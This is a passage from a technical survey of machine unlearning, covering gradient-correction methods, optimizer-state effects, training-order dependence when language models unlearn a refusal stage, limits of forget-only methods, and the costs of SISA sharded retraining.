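The order of the batches does not affect the sum of gradients, because every gradient is taken at the initial weights. The correction terms do depend on the order, because the term for each batch is −η times that batch's Hessian times the total change in the weights before it.

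In the two-step example, the gradients at the initial weight are −4 and −1, so their sum moves the weight to 2.5. The only correction term, −0.5 × 1 × 2 = −1, brings it to the actual result of 1.5. Removing the deleted example's gradient takes away 2 and leaves −0.5, the same wrong answer as before. But the correction term also came from the deleted example, and removing it too gives 0.5, the correct weight.

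Thudi and colleagues proposed removing only the gradient part. Their method computes one gradient for the deleted example, multiplies it by the learning rate and the number of times the example was used, divides it by the batch size and adds the result to the final weights. This requires no log of updates. They omitted the correction terms because, with one example per batch, computing even the largest of them would take at least as much computation as training.

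To measure what remains, they used the distance between the unlearned weights and those of a retrained model, which they called the verification error. If it is small enough, the two models make almost the same predictions. Because measuring it takes a retrained model, they also derived a substitute from the correction terms, the unlearning error:

η² × σ × (distance from initial to final weights) × (t − 1)/2

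Here σ is the largest curvature in any direction, averaged over the training run. Unlearning should therefore be harder after more updates, on a more sharply curved loss surface, or when training has moved the weights further.

Across 160 combinations of network, batch size and other settings, the correlation between the two measures was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. When only the number of updates varied, it was 0.93 in one test and 0.97 in another. The unlearning error also predicted the verification error of amnesiac unlearning, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.81.

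They learned much less from a membership test. The test's privacy risk score estimates how likely an example is to have been in the training data. After amnesiac unlearning, the correlation between this score and the verification error was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. The perfect membership results that Graves and colleagues reported are therefore poor evidence that subtraction brings the weights close to those of a retrained model.

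Thudi and colleagues then tried to make unlearning easier by adding a penalty to the loss that keeps the weights closer to where they started. It worked well for DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The verification error fell from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the unlearning error from 132 to 91, but accuracy also fell, from 77% to 69%. The strongest penalty lowered the unlearning error to 11.5 and accuracy to 35%. A low error can simply mean that the network has learned little, since an untrained network would have a verification error of zero.

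The experiments tested a narrower task than full deletion. In most of them, the researchers trained a network on all the data for several epochs, then left out a single batch from the next stretch of training, so the comparison model had already trained on that batch. The results show how the effect of one update changes over later steps, but not whether the method can remove everything a network has learned from an example. The researchers also used a constant learning rate and left out data augmentation, momentum and the Adam optimizer because their derivation does not cover them.

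### A correction vector for every example

Later methods followed the actual path of training instead of approximating everything from the initial weights. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prepares a correction vector for each training example, starting at zero. At every update, the program multiplies the existing vector by I − ηH, with H evaluated at the network's current weights. If the example is in the batch, the program also adds its gradient, scaled by the learning rate and batch size. To delete the example, the owner adds its vector to the final weights.

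In the two-step example, the vector is −2 after the step on the deleted example and −1 after the step on the retained one. Adding −1 to the final weight of 1.5 gives the correct weight, 0.5. The program doesn't need the full Hessian, because it can calculate the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, with about as much computation as a gradient takes. To delete several examples, the owner adds their vectors together, which ignores any interaction between the examples.

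Qiao and colleagues deleted 20% of a small MNIST network's training images, one at a time. The deletions took 0.027 seconds in total, about 26,000 times as fast as retraining after each one. But preparing the vectors took 534 seconds, and the reported speed-up implies that all the retraining would have taken only about 690 seconds, so the method saved little computation overall. Accuracy was 91.5%, about 2 points lower than after retraining, compared with 83.5% for a Newton step.

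Preparation time grows with the square of the number of examples, and storage grows with the number of examples times the number of weights. For 50,000 examples and a ResNet-18, the vectors would take up more than 2 terabytes. An owner can reduce this by keeping one vector per user instead of one per example.

The method also depends on how stable training is. The table shows how far the corrected weights are from those of a retrained model at different learning rates, in runs with a single seed.

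| Learning rate | Logistic regression, 1% deleted | Logistic regression, 30% deleted | Small network, 1% deleted | Small network, 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.210 | 0.167 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.217 | 0.437 | 2.72 |
| 0.3 | 5.58 | 40.6 | 122 | 2,455 |

At a learning rate of 0.3, the steps overshoot in the most sharply curved directions, and the factors make the correction vectors grow instead of shrink. This happens even in logistic regression, where the loss is convex, but the effect is far stronger in the network, and adding the vectors then ruins the model.

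Qiao and colleagues state that their error bound does not require a convex loss, but say they know of no popular non-convex problem that satisfies all its conditions. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) bounds the error of a similar estimate by assuming that the learning rate and the curvature both decline during training. The factors then approach 1, so later updates magnify an early change less. This assumption may be too optimistic, because Qiao and colleagues cite evidence that the largest curvature in successful training runs can fluctuate just above 2/η, where a difference grows slightly with every update.

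Other researchers have used the same products of factors to measure the influence of training data. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes a method called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and uses an average curvature and gradient for each. According to the paper, following the training path this way does not require the model to have converged.

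The MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom instead works backwards from one output, such as the loss on a test image, and calculates the effect of every training example on it. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one backward calculation is enough to predict how that output would change after deleting any subset of the data. But unlearning by this method would take a separate backward pass for every weight to calculate a complete set of corrected weights, whereas a forward calculation gives one example's effect on all the weights.

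Estimates of the computation required differ. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* describes it as comparable to that of training, while Lee and colleagues estimate T + T log T training steps for a run of T steps. If the logarithm is base 2, that would be about 16 times the original number of steps for a run of 35,000 steps.

### Deleted data in the optimizer state

The updates described so far depend only on the current weights and batch, but an update can also depend on the optimizer state. With momentum, this state is a running total of past gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights.

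Suppose the two-step example uses momentum, and the program halves the running total of gradients before adding each new one. After the step on the deleted example, the weight is 2 and the total is −4. To remove the example, the owner correctly resets the weight to 0 but leaves the total at −4. The gradient on the retained example is −1, so the total becomes −2 − 1 = −3 and the weight moves to 1.5. Without the deleted example, the total would be −1 and the weight 0.5. The leftover total has brought back part of the deleted example's effect.

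*Form and Function* (Stewart, 2026) studies this problem in online L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the inverse Hessian from recent changes in the weights and gradients. In the main experiment, the optimizer stored the ten most recent pairs of changes and processed a stream of 5,000 synthetic examples. Stewart deleted five of them after step 500, compared the weights and the optimizer's memory with those of a run that had skipped the deleted examples, and added up the differences over the remaining 4,500 steps.

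Correcting only the weights gave a total error of about 5.62 × 10⁷, compared with 1.69 × 10⁷ for doing nothing. Resetting the memory did better than doing nothing but did not restore the run. Rerunning a recent part of the stream without the deleted examples exactly restored both the weights and the memory when that part included all the deletions.

Correcting the weights usually did less harm than the threefold gap suggests. On quadratic losses, it was slightly better than doing nothing (1.06 against 1.14), and on logistic losses it was slightly worse (1.05 million against 1.01 million). The correction was also unreliable. For randomly chosen deletions, it immediately raised the combined error from 188 to 322. Since it did not change the memory, it must have moved the weights further from their target.

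Recent deletions provide better evidence for Stewart's argument. Correcting the weights cut the initial error from 331 to 123, but the total error over the following steps fell by only about 2%. Waiting for the old pairs to leave the memory did not solve the problem either, because the deleted examples had already changed the weights from which the optimizer computed its later pairs.

These experiments used convex losses and only 25 weights, so the size of the effect in deep networks is unknown. A companion paper, *Shape of Memory* (2026), argues that definitions of unlearning based on similar weights are incomplete for optimizers with a memory. This matters most if the owner plans to continue training or keeps the optimizer state in a checkpoint. An owner who has finished training can delete the state.

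How long a deleted example stays in the optimizer's state depends on the optimizer. Adam keeps one running average of the gradients and another of their squares. With Adam's usual settings, a gradient's weight falls below 1% of its initial value after 44 updates in the first average and after about 4,600 in the second. Even if the owner corrected the weights perfectly, the deleted example would still affect the size of Adam's steps for thousands of updates.

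## Language models trained on the same datasets in different orders

Developers usually train a language model in stages, each with its own data. They start with general text, then use examples of following instructions, and then, for instance, specialist material or refusals of dangerous requests. The order of the stages affects the finished weights, much as the order of batches does within a single run. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues asked what this means for an owner who wants a model to unlearn one stage's data but doesn't know the order of the stages.

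Their standard is retrain equivalence, which compares predictions instead of weights. For m test inputs, the distance between an unlearned model and a retrained one is

d = (1/m) × (sum over the test inputs of the squared difference between the two predictions)

The unlearned model passes if d is at most a chosen tolerance ε. This definition compares two individual models and does not separately account for the training seed.

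Yu and colleagues studied local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. This makes it fast because the computation depends on the size of the forget set, not on the billions of words in the rest of the training data. They tested three methods. Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the forget-set answers. NPO starts with the same update but weakens it as an answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model. SimNPO weakens the update as the answer's own probability falls, without comparing it to the original model's.

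### A small gap that ascent enlarges

In the one-weight model from the first section, each update moved the weight halfway to the example. Training on 8 and then 4 gave a weight of 4, and the reverse order gave 5. Suppose each number is a training stage and the owner wants to delete the 8. Retraining on the 4 alone gives 2, so 2 is the target for both models. Gradient ascent on the 8 moves the weight away from 8, and with a suitable learning rate, each step increases the distance by 10%.

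| Ascent steps | Trained on 8, then 4 | Trained on 4, then 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 3.61 | 1.46 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 2.15 | 1.95 |
| 50 | −462 | −344 | 117 |

The model that learned the 8 first comes close to the target after four steps, while the one that learned it last takes seven. An owner who knew the training order could stop at the right step, but no fixed number of steps works for both models.

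Yu and colleagues proved a general version for linear regression with two training stages. Each stage minimizes the squared error on its own data plus a penalty on the squared distance from the previous stage's weights. If gap(0) is the difference between the weights that the two orders produce, then after t steps of gradient ascent

gap(t) = (I + M)^t × gap(0), where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Here η is the learning rate, k is the number of examples in the forget set, and X is the matrix of their inputs. The formula doesn't include the correct outputs because they add the same amount to both models' updates. The factor I + M has the same form as I − ηH, which governs differences within one training run, but the sign is reversed because gradient ascent increases the loss. In a direction where M has eigenvalue 0.1, a gap of 0.1 grows by 10% per step and reaches about 11.7 after 50 steps. In directions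 orthogonal to every input in the forget set, the gap doesn't change.

The growing gap in the weights also shows up in the predictions. After some number of steps, the distance d between the two models is at least

(σ² × s² / 4m) × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where s is the length of the part of the initial gap that lies in the forget set's directions, ρ is an average growth rate for that part, and σ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions. If both models were within ε of one retrained model, the distance between them could be at most 4ε, because the two errors add up and d squares the result. Once d exceeds 4ε, at least one model has therefore missed the target. The theorem doesn't identify which one, and both may have missed it.

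The loss in every stage is convex, as in the one-weight example, so path dependence does not require a non-convex loss surface. The order matters because the later stage does not erase the effect of the earlier one. The penalty stops each stage partway, and in a model with more weights than examples, each stage also leaves the weights unchanged in directions its examples don't use. Ascent then increases the remaining difference.

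The exponential growth matters less in practice than the table suggests. By step 50, both models are hundreds of units from the target, and nobody would run gradient ascent for that long. Yu and colleagues recognize this and use their experiments to test whether models trained in different orders already diverge during the first few updates.

### Refusals learned first, second, third or last

The experiments used five base models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 13 billion weights, and Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion. Each model went through four stages of fine-tuning:

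| Stage | Examples | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 4,000 | 10 |
| Facts about the invented authors of TOFU | 4,000 | 4 |
| School mathematics from the GSM8K collection | 8,000 | 2 |
| Refusals of unsafe requests | 4,500 | 2 |

The refusals were the forget set. Yu and colleagues kept the other three stages in the same order and put the refusals first, second, third or last, which gave 20 trained models. They then applied each of the three methods to every model for one epoch. They restarted the optimizer at each stage, so running averages from an earlier stage cannot explain the differences.

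The forget score is the drop in the average log-probability of the standard refusal and 20 similar phrases. The table gives some of the results.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 8B, gradient ascent | Llama 8B, NPO | Llama 13B, gradient ascent | Qwen 1.5B, gradient ascent | Qwen 14B, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 2.18 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.24 |
| Second | 7.20 | 2.21 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 0.64 |
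| Third | 8.22 | 3.45 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 1.97 |
| Last | 2.92 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

Models that had learned the refusals last usually forgot them most slowly, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. They report one exception, Qwen 1.5B with SimNPO. Their figures contain a second, in the last column above, so the effect appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method.

Part of the explanation may be that a model assigns a probability close to 1 to an answer it has just learned. The gradient of the log-probability is then close to zero, so gradient ascent starts slowly. For a choice between two words, the gradient is 20 times as large at a probability of 0.8 as at 0.99. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some Llama models with nearly identical predictions before unlearning also diverged. Yu and colleagues suggest that the falling learning rate at the end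 of training fits the model especially closely to the last stage's data, but they leave the mechanism open.

The damage to other abilities also depended on the order. With gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K varied by 24 percentage points across the four orders for Llama 13B and by 28 points for Qwen 14B. The paper does not make clear whether a positive change is a gain or a loss, but the spread is the same either way.

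Results from two of the Llama 1B models suggest that the models differ in more than how fast they forget, and that an owner could not compensate just by changing the number of steps. Under SimNPO, the models that had learned the refusals second and third had almost the same forget score, about 1.47, but their changes in GSM8K accuracy differed by 26 points. In the Qwen 14B model that had learned the refusals last, gradient ascent even made the refusals more probable, while the log-probability of the correct TOFU answers changed by about 0.56. Both changed very little in the Qwen 14B model that had learned the refusals first.

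Because training takes a lot of compute, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds only for Qwen 1.5B. For each order, the results were similar across seeds over the first few updates and then diverged. The recency effect persisted under a different learning-rate schedule. It also appeared at every learning rate they tried in Qwen 1.5B, but only at the higher ones in the Llama model. At the highest rate, the Qwen model that had learned the refusals last was the slowest to forget them and lost the most of its other knowledge, so slow forgetting is not a reliable sign that a method is doing little damage.

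An owner who has lost the training records might still be able to recover the training order from the model. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on several sets of facts in turn. The model's internal activations for questions about these facts lay along a line in the order of training. Retraining on an older set moved its activations to the most recent position, and the pattern survived further training on mixed data. None of the unlearning methods that Yu and colleagues tested used such information.

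### Whether a paraphrase is forgotten too

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also removes another. For each of 40 unsafe prompts, they wrote a refusal and two differently worded openings of a compliant answer. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on the three sets of responses in each of the six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings.

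In four of the six orders, only the targeted wording became less probable. In the other two, where the model had learned the targeted wording first, the alternative wording also became less probable, and both ended up less probable than the refusal. The difference was clear after ten epochs of unlearning. The position of the targeted wording therefore seems to matter more than the order of the other two sets, although 40 prompts are a narrow basis for a general rule.

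Yu and colleagues call the narrower result superficial forgetting, which they consider often undesirable, and the broader one deep forgetting. By the standard of retrain equivalence, however, superficial forgetting is the better result here, because the alternative wording was in the retain set and a retrained model would have learned it. Deep forgetting removes something the owner never asked to delete. It would be the right goal for someone who wanted to remove the behaviour itself, which Triantafillou and colleagues treat as a separate task from removing listed examples.

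Other work gives the same reason for caution when a deleted fact remains in a model. According to *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), unlearning one example in a language model usually has little effect on what the model learned from similar examples. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence that near-duplicates in the retained data can preserve a model's behaviour even after exact retraining without the deleted records.

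### How far the impossibility extends

Yu and colleagues conclude that, for models trained in stages, no local unlearning method can achieve retrain equivalence without information about the training history. On their project page, they limit the claim to cases where the order of the stages is unknown. The claim does not cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or rely on the stronger access that certified methods require.

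Even within these limits, the conclusion is broader than the proof. The theorem covers gradient ascent in linear regression, and the experiments add two related methods. Yu and colleagues have not ruled out every other local method that might bring two different sets of weights to the same result. In the one-weight example, the weights 4 and 5 are different inputs, so a method could in principle take a different number of steps from each to reach the same result.

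Their experiments also compare the different orders only with one another, so they do not show how far any unlearned model was from one retrained without the refusals. When the refusals came last, a checkpoint saved just before them would have been such a retrained model, because it had completed only the other three stages. It would have been the right target for all four orders, since those three stages always came in the same sequence. An owner who had kept that checkpoint could also go back to it, at least if the data to be deleted came last.

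*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026), the most direct follow-up from that year, proves a more general limit on methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. While Yu and colleagues considered two trained models with one target, Radić and colleagues consider one trained model with two possible targets, where no such method can always be right.

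A simple example is a classifier that learns a threshold by storing the smallest number labelled positive. If one dataset has the positive examples 3 and 5 and another has 3 and 9, training gives a threshold of 3 in both cases. After the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and the same deletion request in both cases, so even if it chooses its answer at random, it must use the same distribution of answers for both datasets. That distribution cannot be close to both 5 and 9.

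Radić and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on a certificate's ε, which limits how different the distributions of unlearned and retrained models can be. The greater the distance between possible targets relative to any noise the method adds, the larger ε has to be. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, the targets can be any distance apart, so no finite ε works for every dataset, even if the owner deletes only one example.

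The same problem occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The loss is convex and has exactly one minimum, so the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose the model has one weight per category and predicts labels of +1 or −1. With a penalty constant of 1, each weight is the sum of the category's labels divided by one more than their number. A category with one label of each kind gets a weight of 0, and so does a category with three of each. If one +1 is deleted, the correct weight becomes −1/2 in the smaller category and −1/6 in the larger, so the trained weight alone is not enough to determine the correction.

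To support this kind of unlearning, a model must therefore store more about its data than prediction requires. Suppose a threshold classifier is trained on 1,000 examples drawn from about a million possible values. In the setting that Radić and colleagues analyse, the threshold carries about 10 bits of information about the data, but the model would need to store at least about 1,000 bits to support exact deletion of up to 100 examples.

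These bounds apply to the hardest requests. Forget-only unlearning can still work when the model happens to contain the information the method needs. Large neural networks memorize a good deal of their training data, but Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use this memorized data. They also have not calculated their bounds for modern networks.

A small amount of stored information can be enough in simple models. In the ridge example, the owner could keep the number of labels in each category and their sum, then subtract the deleted label from both. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) applies this idea to the last layer of a large model whose other layers stay fixed. The server keeps two matrices of sums over the retained data and calculates the layer's weights from them:

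W = (S + γI)⁻¹ G

S and G are the two matrices and γ is the penalty constant. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the order of additions and deletions does not matter, and the result is exactly the layer that retraining would give. The method gives up locality in return for retrain equivalence and independence from the training history. It works only because ridge regression depends on the data solely through these sums, and it does not change what the fixed layers have learned.

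Yu and colleagues also mention the option of giving up retrain equivalence and judging unlearning by more practical measures. *Position* defends retrain equivalence. If an ability comes from the forget set, a retrained model would lack it, so an unlearned model should lack it too. A method that preserves the ability may be useful for editing or suppressing a model's behaviour, but under this definition it is not unlearning. The drop in mathematical accuracy in the experiments of Yu and colleagues would therefore be a failure only if the retrained model did better.

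### Deleted examples that resemble retained ones

Gradient ascent can also fail when a model has been trained in a single stage. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues attribute such failures to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. If the owner picks the forget set at random, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on test data. For a forget set of n examples, the probability that the two accuracies differ by at least a fraction x is at most

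2 × exp(−2nx²)

With 1,000 deleted examples, the probability of a difference of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Gradient ascent worsens predictions on the forget set without limit, so it moves the model away from this target unless it stops at the right moment.

The researchers compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10. They tested gradient ascent alone and combined with gradient descent on the retain set. Most runs either barely changed the network or ruined it. With a forget set of only ten random images, some runs of gradient ascent seemed to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. A model owner without retrained models to compare against would not know which run to choose. On a forget set containing 0.2% of the data, the combined method had some success but took about a quarter of the computation of retraining.

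They also analysed a convex problem, a version of logistic regression with an exponential loss. Suppose 450 of 900 retained examples and 40 of 100 deleted ones push one weight up, and the other examples do not affect it. With a penalty constant of 0.1, their formulas give a weight of 1.32 in the original model and 1.33 after retraining. Retraining raises the weight slightly because the examples that push it up make up a larger share of the retain set than of the full data. Combined descent and ascent lowers it to 0.57, because subtracting the deleted examples' average gradient cancels most of the retained examples' push. Every step moves the weight further from its retrained value, so even if the method stopped early, the result would be worse than the original model.

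In a non-convex model, the damage can outlast further training. In another of their examples, the data form four groups, one of which contains four identical points, and the owner asks to delete two of these. Retraining would still use the other two. Combining descent on the retained points with ascent on the deleted ones makes the gradients of the two identical pairs cancel, as though the whole group had been deleted. The model moves to a different minimum, where it misclassifies the group's two remaining points, and further training on the retain set does not bring it back.

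How much unlearning damages a retained example depends on how closely that example resembles the deleted one. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that after gradient ascent in linear regression, the main part of the extra error on a retained example is proportional to the square of its overlap with the deleted example, measured by the inner product of their inputs. Half the overlap therefore gives about a quarter of the extra error, and no overlap gives almost none.

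Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, looked for similar effects in deep networks. They measured how entangled the two sets are from the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each image. Their entanglement score is

(spread within the retain set + spread within the forget set) / (half the sum of the squared distances of the two sets' averages from the overall average)

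The score is high when the sets are spread out but their averages are close together. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets of 3,000 images each, with average scores of 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They rated each unlearned network by how closely its accuracy matched that of a retrained one on the forget, retain and test sets. Gaps of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, for example, give a rating of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81, and a perfect match gives 1.

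Every method did worse on highly entangled sets than on weakly entangled ones. The difference was largest for methods that train the network on wrong labels for the forget set. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training the network on a wrong label for one image also changes its predictions for retained images with similar embeddings.

They identified memorization as a second source of difficulty. The memorization score of an example is the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. If the score is close to zero, the original network classifies the example correctly about as often as one retrained without it would, so there is little to unlearn. Most methods did worse as the forget set's memorization scores rose. Dividing the forget set into groups with similar properties and unlearning each group separately improved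 several methods. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, report that a method designed for entangled retain and forget sets removed the forget set more faithfully than earlier methods and preserved more accuracy.

Yu and colleagues used the same forget set and retain set in all four orders, so similarity between the datasets can't by itself explain their results. Entanglement as Zhao and colleagues measure it might still play a part, because it depends on the trained network's embeddings, which can change with the order of training. Yu and colleagues did not measure it, so it is unknown whether the order of the stages affects unlearning through entanglement or in some other way.

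## Splitting the training data so that less must be retrained

Retraining on the retain set gives the right result regardless of the order of the training stages or how closely the deleted examples resemble the others. But for the largest models, the computation costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An owner who plans for deletion before training can reduce this cost by training several separate models on different parts of the data, so that each example affects only one model.

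### What it costs to retrain a large model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

For each token, computing the output takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and computing the gradient takes about four more operations per weight.

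The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts such a figure into money by dividing it by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour and multiplying by the hourly price. If a chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, training uses 35% of that speed, and a chip-hour costs $2, the Llama run takes about 30 million chip-hours and costs about $61 million.

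Newer models cost more to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost $490 million. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016.

Developing a model costs far more than its final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. An owner who retrains to delete data already knows which settings work and has to repeat only the final run. The largest companies could afford that occasionally. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *Machine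 Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) suggests collecting deletion requests and handling them together in a yearly retraining. By contrast, retraining Grok 4 for one request a day would cost about $180 billion a year.

### Why the full Hessian is out of reach

Size also rules out the exact Newton step. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which take up 128 exabytes at two bytes each. Because the matrix is symmetric, only half of it would need to be stored, but inverting it would still take around 5 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 700,000 times the computation needed to train the same model on 15 trillion tokens.

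Researchers therefore use approximations, each of which discards something.

| Approximation | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | The curvature for each weight on its own | All interactions between weights |
| Kronecker-factored | Two small matrices per layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs | Interactions between layers, and any link between inputs and gradients |
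| Low-rank | The directions of sharpest curvature | Differences among all the other directions |

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a Hessian block of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while its two Kronecker factors have 34 million in total. But the information lost in approximation matters for unlearning, because the flat directions that a low-rank approximation treats alike are the ones in which the Newton step could be largest.

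Another option is to correct only some of the weights. *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* describes a statistical test that selects the weights most relevant to the deleted example, which makes the method usable on networks with hundreds of millions of weights. Any trace of the example in the other weights remains.

### Shards, slices and votes

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which needs no second derivatives. The owner splits the data at random into equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate network on each. No gradients or weights pass between the networks. The networks vote on the class of each new input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. To delete an example, the owner retrains only the network whose shard contained it.

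Dividing a shard into slices further reduces retraining. With four slices, for example, the owner trains the network on slice 1 and saves a checkpoint. Training then continues on slices 1 and 2 together, then on slices 1 to 3, and finally on all four, with a checkpoint after each stage. If the deleted example was in slice 3, the owner goes back to the checkpoint saved after slice 2 and repeats the last two stages without the example.

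The voting rule must not depend on the training data, or it would need unlearning too. Bourtoule and colleagues tried training an additional model to weight the votes, but the gain in accuracy was too small to justify retraining that model as well.

SISA is an exact method because of how it retrains, or as Liu puts it, "The algorithm is the proof." It restarts from a checkpoint saved before the network trained on the deleted example, then trains only on retained data. The result therefore has the same distribution as SISA training on the retain set alone.

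### The cost of one deletion

Computing time is roughly proportional to the number of examples processed. With N examples split evenly into S shards, a deletion means training on N/S − 1 examples instead of N − 1, so 20 shards make retraining about 20 times as fast.

The saving from slices depends on which slice contains the example to be removed. A network that trains for 10 epochs on a shard of 1,000 examples processes 10,000 examples in total. If the shard is split into four equal slices, and each stage adds one slice and trains for four epochs, the stages process 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 examples, for the same total.

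| Slice containing the deleted example | Stages to repeat | Examples to process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 4,000 |

The average is 7,500, or three quarters of the full amount. For R slices, the average share is

2/3 + 1/(3R)

Slicing speeds up retraining by at most a factor of 1.5 on average, even with a very large number of slices. Deleting data from an early slice means repeating most of the training stages, and nearly every deletion means repeating the late stages, which use almost the whole shard.

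Slicing did not reduce accuracy in the experiments as long as the total training time stayed the same, but it requires storing a checkpoint for every slice. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the owner must keep 1,000 checkpoints, which would fill 16 terabytes for a model of 8 billion weights at two bytes each.

### The cost of many deletions

If the owner handles K requests one at a time, the expected number of examples to retrain on, leaving slices aside, is

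(N/S + 1/(2S) − 1) × K − K²/(2S)

The last term accounts for shards shrinking as examples leave them. When K is small compared with N, the total is close to KN/S, so each deletion is still about S times as fast as full retraining.

The comparison changes if the owner can wait and handle all K requests together, because a single full retraining would then be enough for all of them. A request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all K requests miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The owner must retrain every shard that at least one request has reached, and the expected number of examples is

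N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

With 20 shards, one deletion request affects 5% of the data, but 60 requests affect about 95%. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears above about three requests per shard.

They tested batches of requests to unlearn 0.003% of each data set, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from the retraining formulas, and only the fourth accounts for slices.

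| Data set | Requests | Share of data in affected shards | Expected speed-up | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 19% | 7.9 | 8.01 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 34% | 4.2 | 4.63 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 60% | 2.2 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet | 39 | 86% | 1.4 | 1.36 |

The speed-up on ImageNet was small because there were more deletion requests, and the difficulty of the task had little effect. At the same deletion rate, a larger data set receives more requests, which soon affect every shard.

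Bourtoule and colleagues argue that real deletion rates are low enough for SISA to help, citing evidence that people request deletion of about one record in a million. For a data set of a billion records, however, that is 1,000 requests. Processed in one batch, they would almost certainly affect all 20 shards, and SISA would save no computation. Processed one at a time without slices, they would take as much computation as 50 full retrainings. SISA is therefore much more useful to an owner who has to delete data promptly than to one who can collect requests into batches.

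### What separate networks give up

On Purchase and SVHN, SISA with 20 shards lost less than 2 points of accuracy. On ImageNet it lost 19.45 points of top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five predictions. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so each of 20 networks trains on only about 64 images per class.

Averaging the networks' confidence scores instead of counting votes recovered about 4 points on average, because a vote ignores a network's second choice. Transfer learning helped more, though the test used a different task. Every network started from one already trained on ImageNet and was then trained on CIFAR-100, which was split into 10 shards. The ensemble lost about 4 points of ordinary accuracy and less than 1 point of top-5 accuracy compared with a single network. But every network then depends on the ImageNet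 data, so the owner cannot delete an ImageNet image by retraining one shard.

The number of shards an owner can use depends on the task. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 5 points with more than 20 shards, even on simple data. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 shards to 200 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on two tabular datasets and by 2.2 on short film reviews. On one of the tabular datasets, the time to retrain a shard fell from 3.4 seconds to 0.026.

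More shards also mean more networks to train and maintain, a dilemma that the survey *SoK* (2026) considers unresolved. Every prediction has to run through all of these networks. For large language models, Liu raises a further objection based on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve with more weights and more data. Twenty models, each trained on a twentieth of the data, lose much of that improvement.

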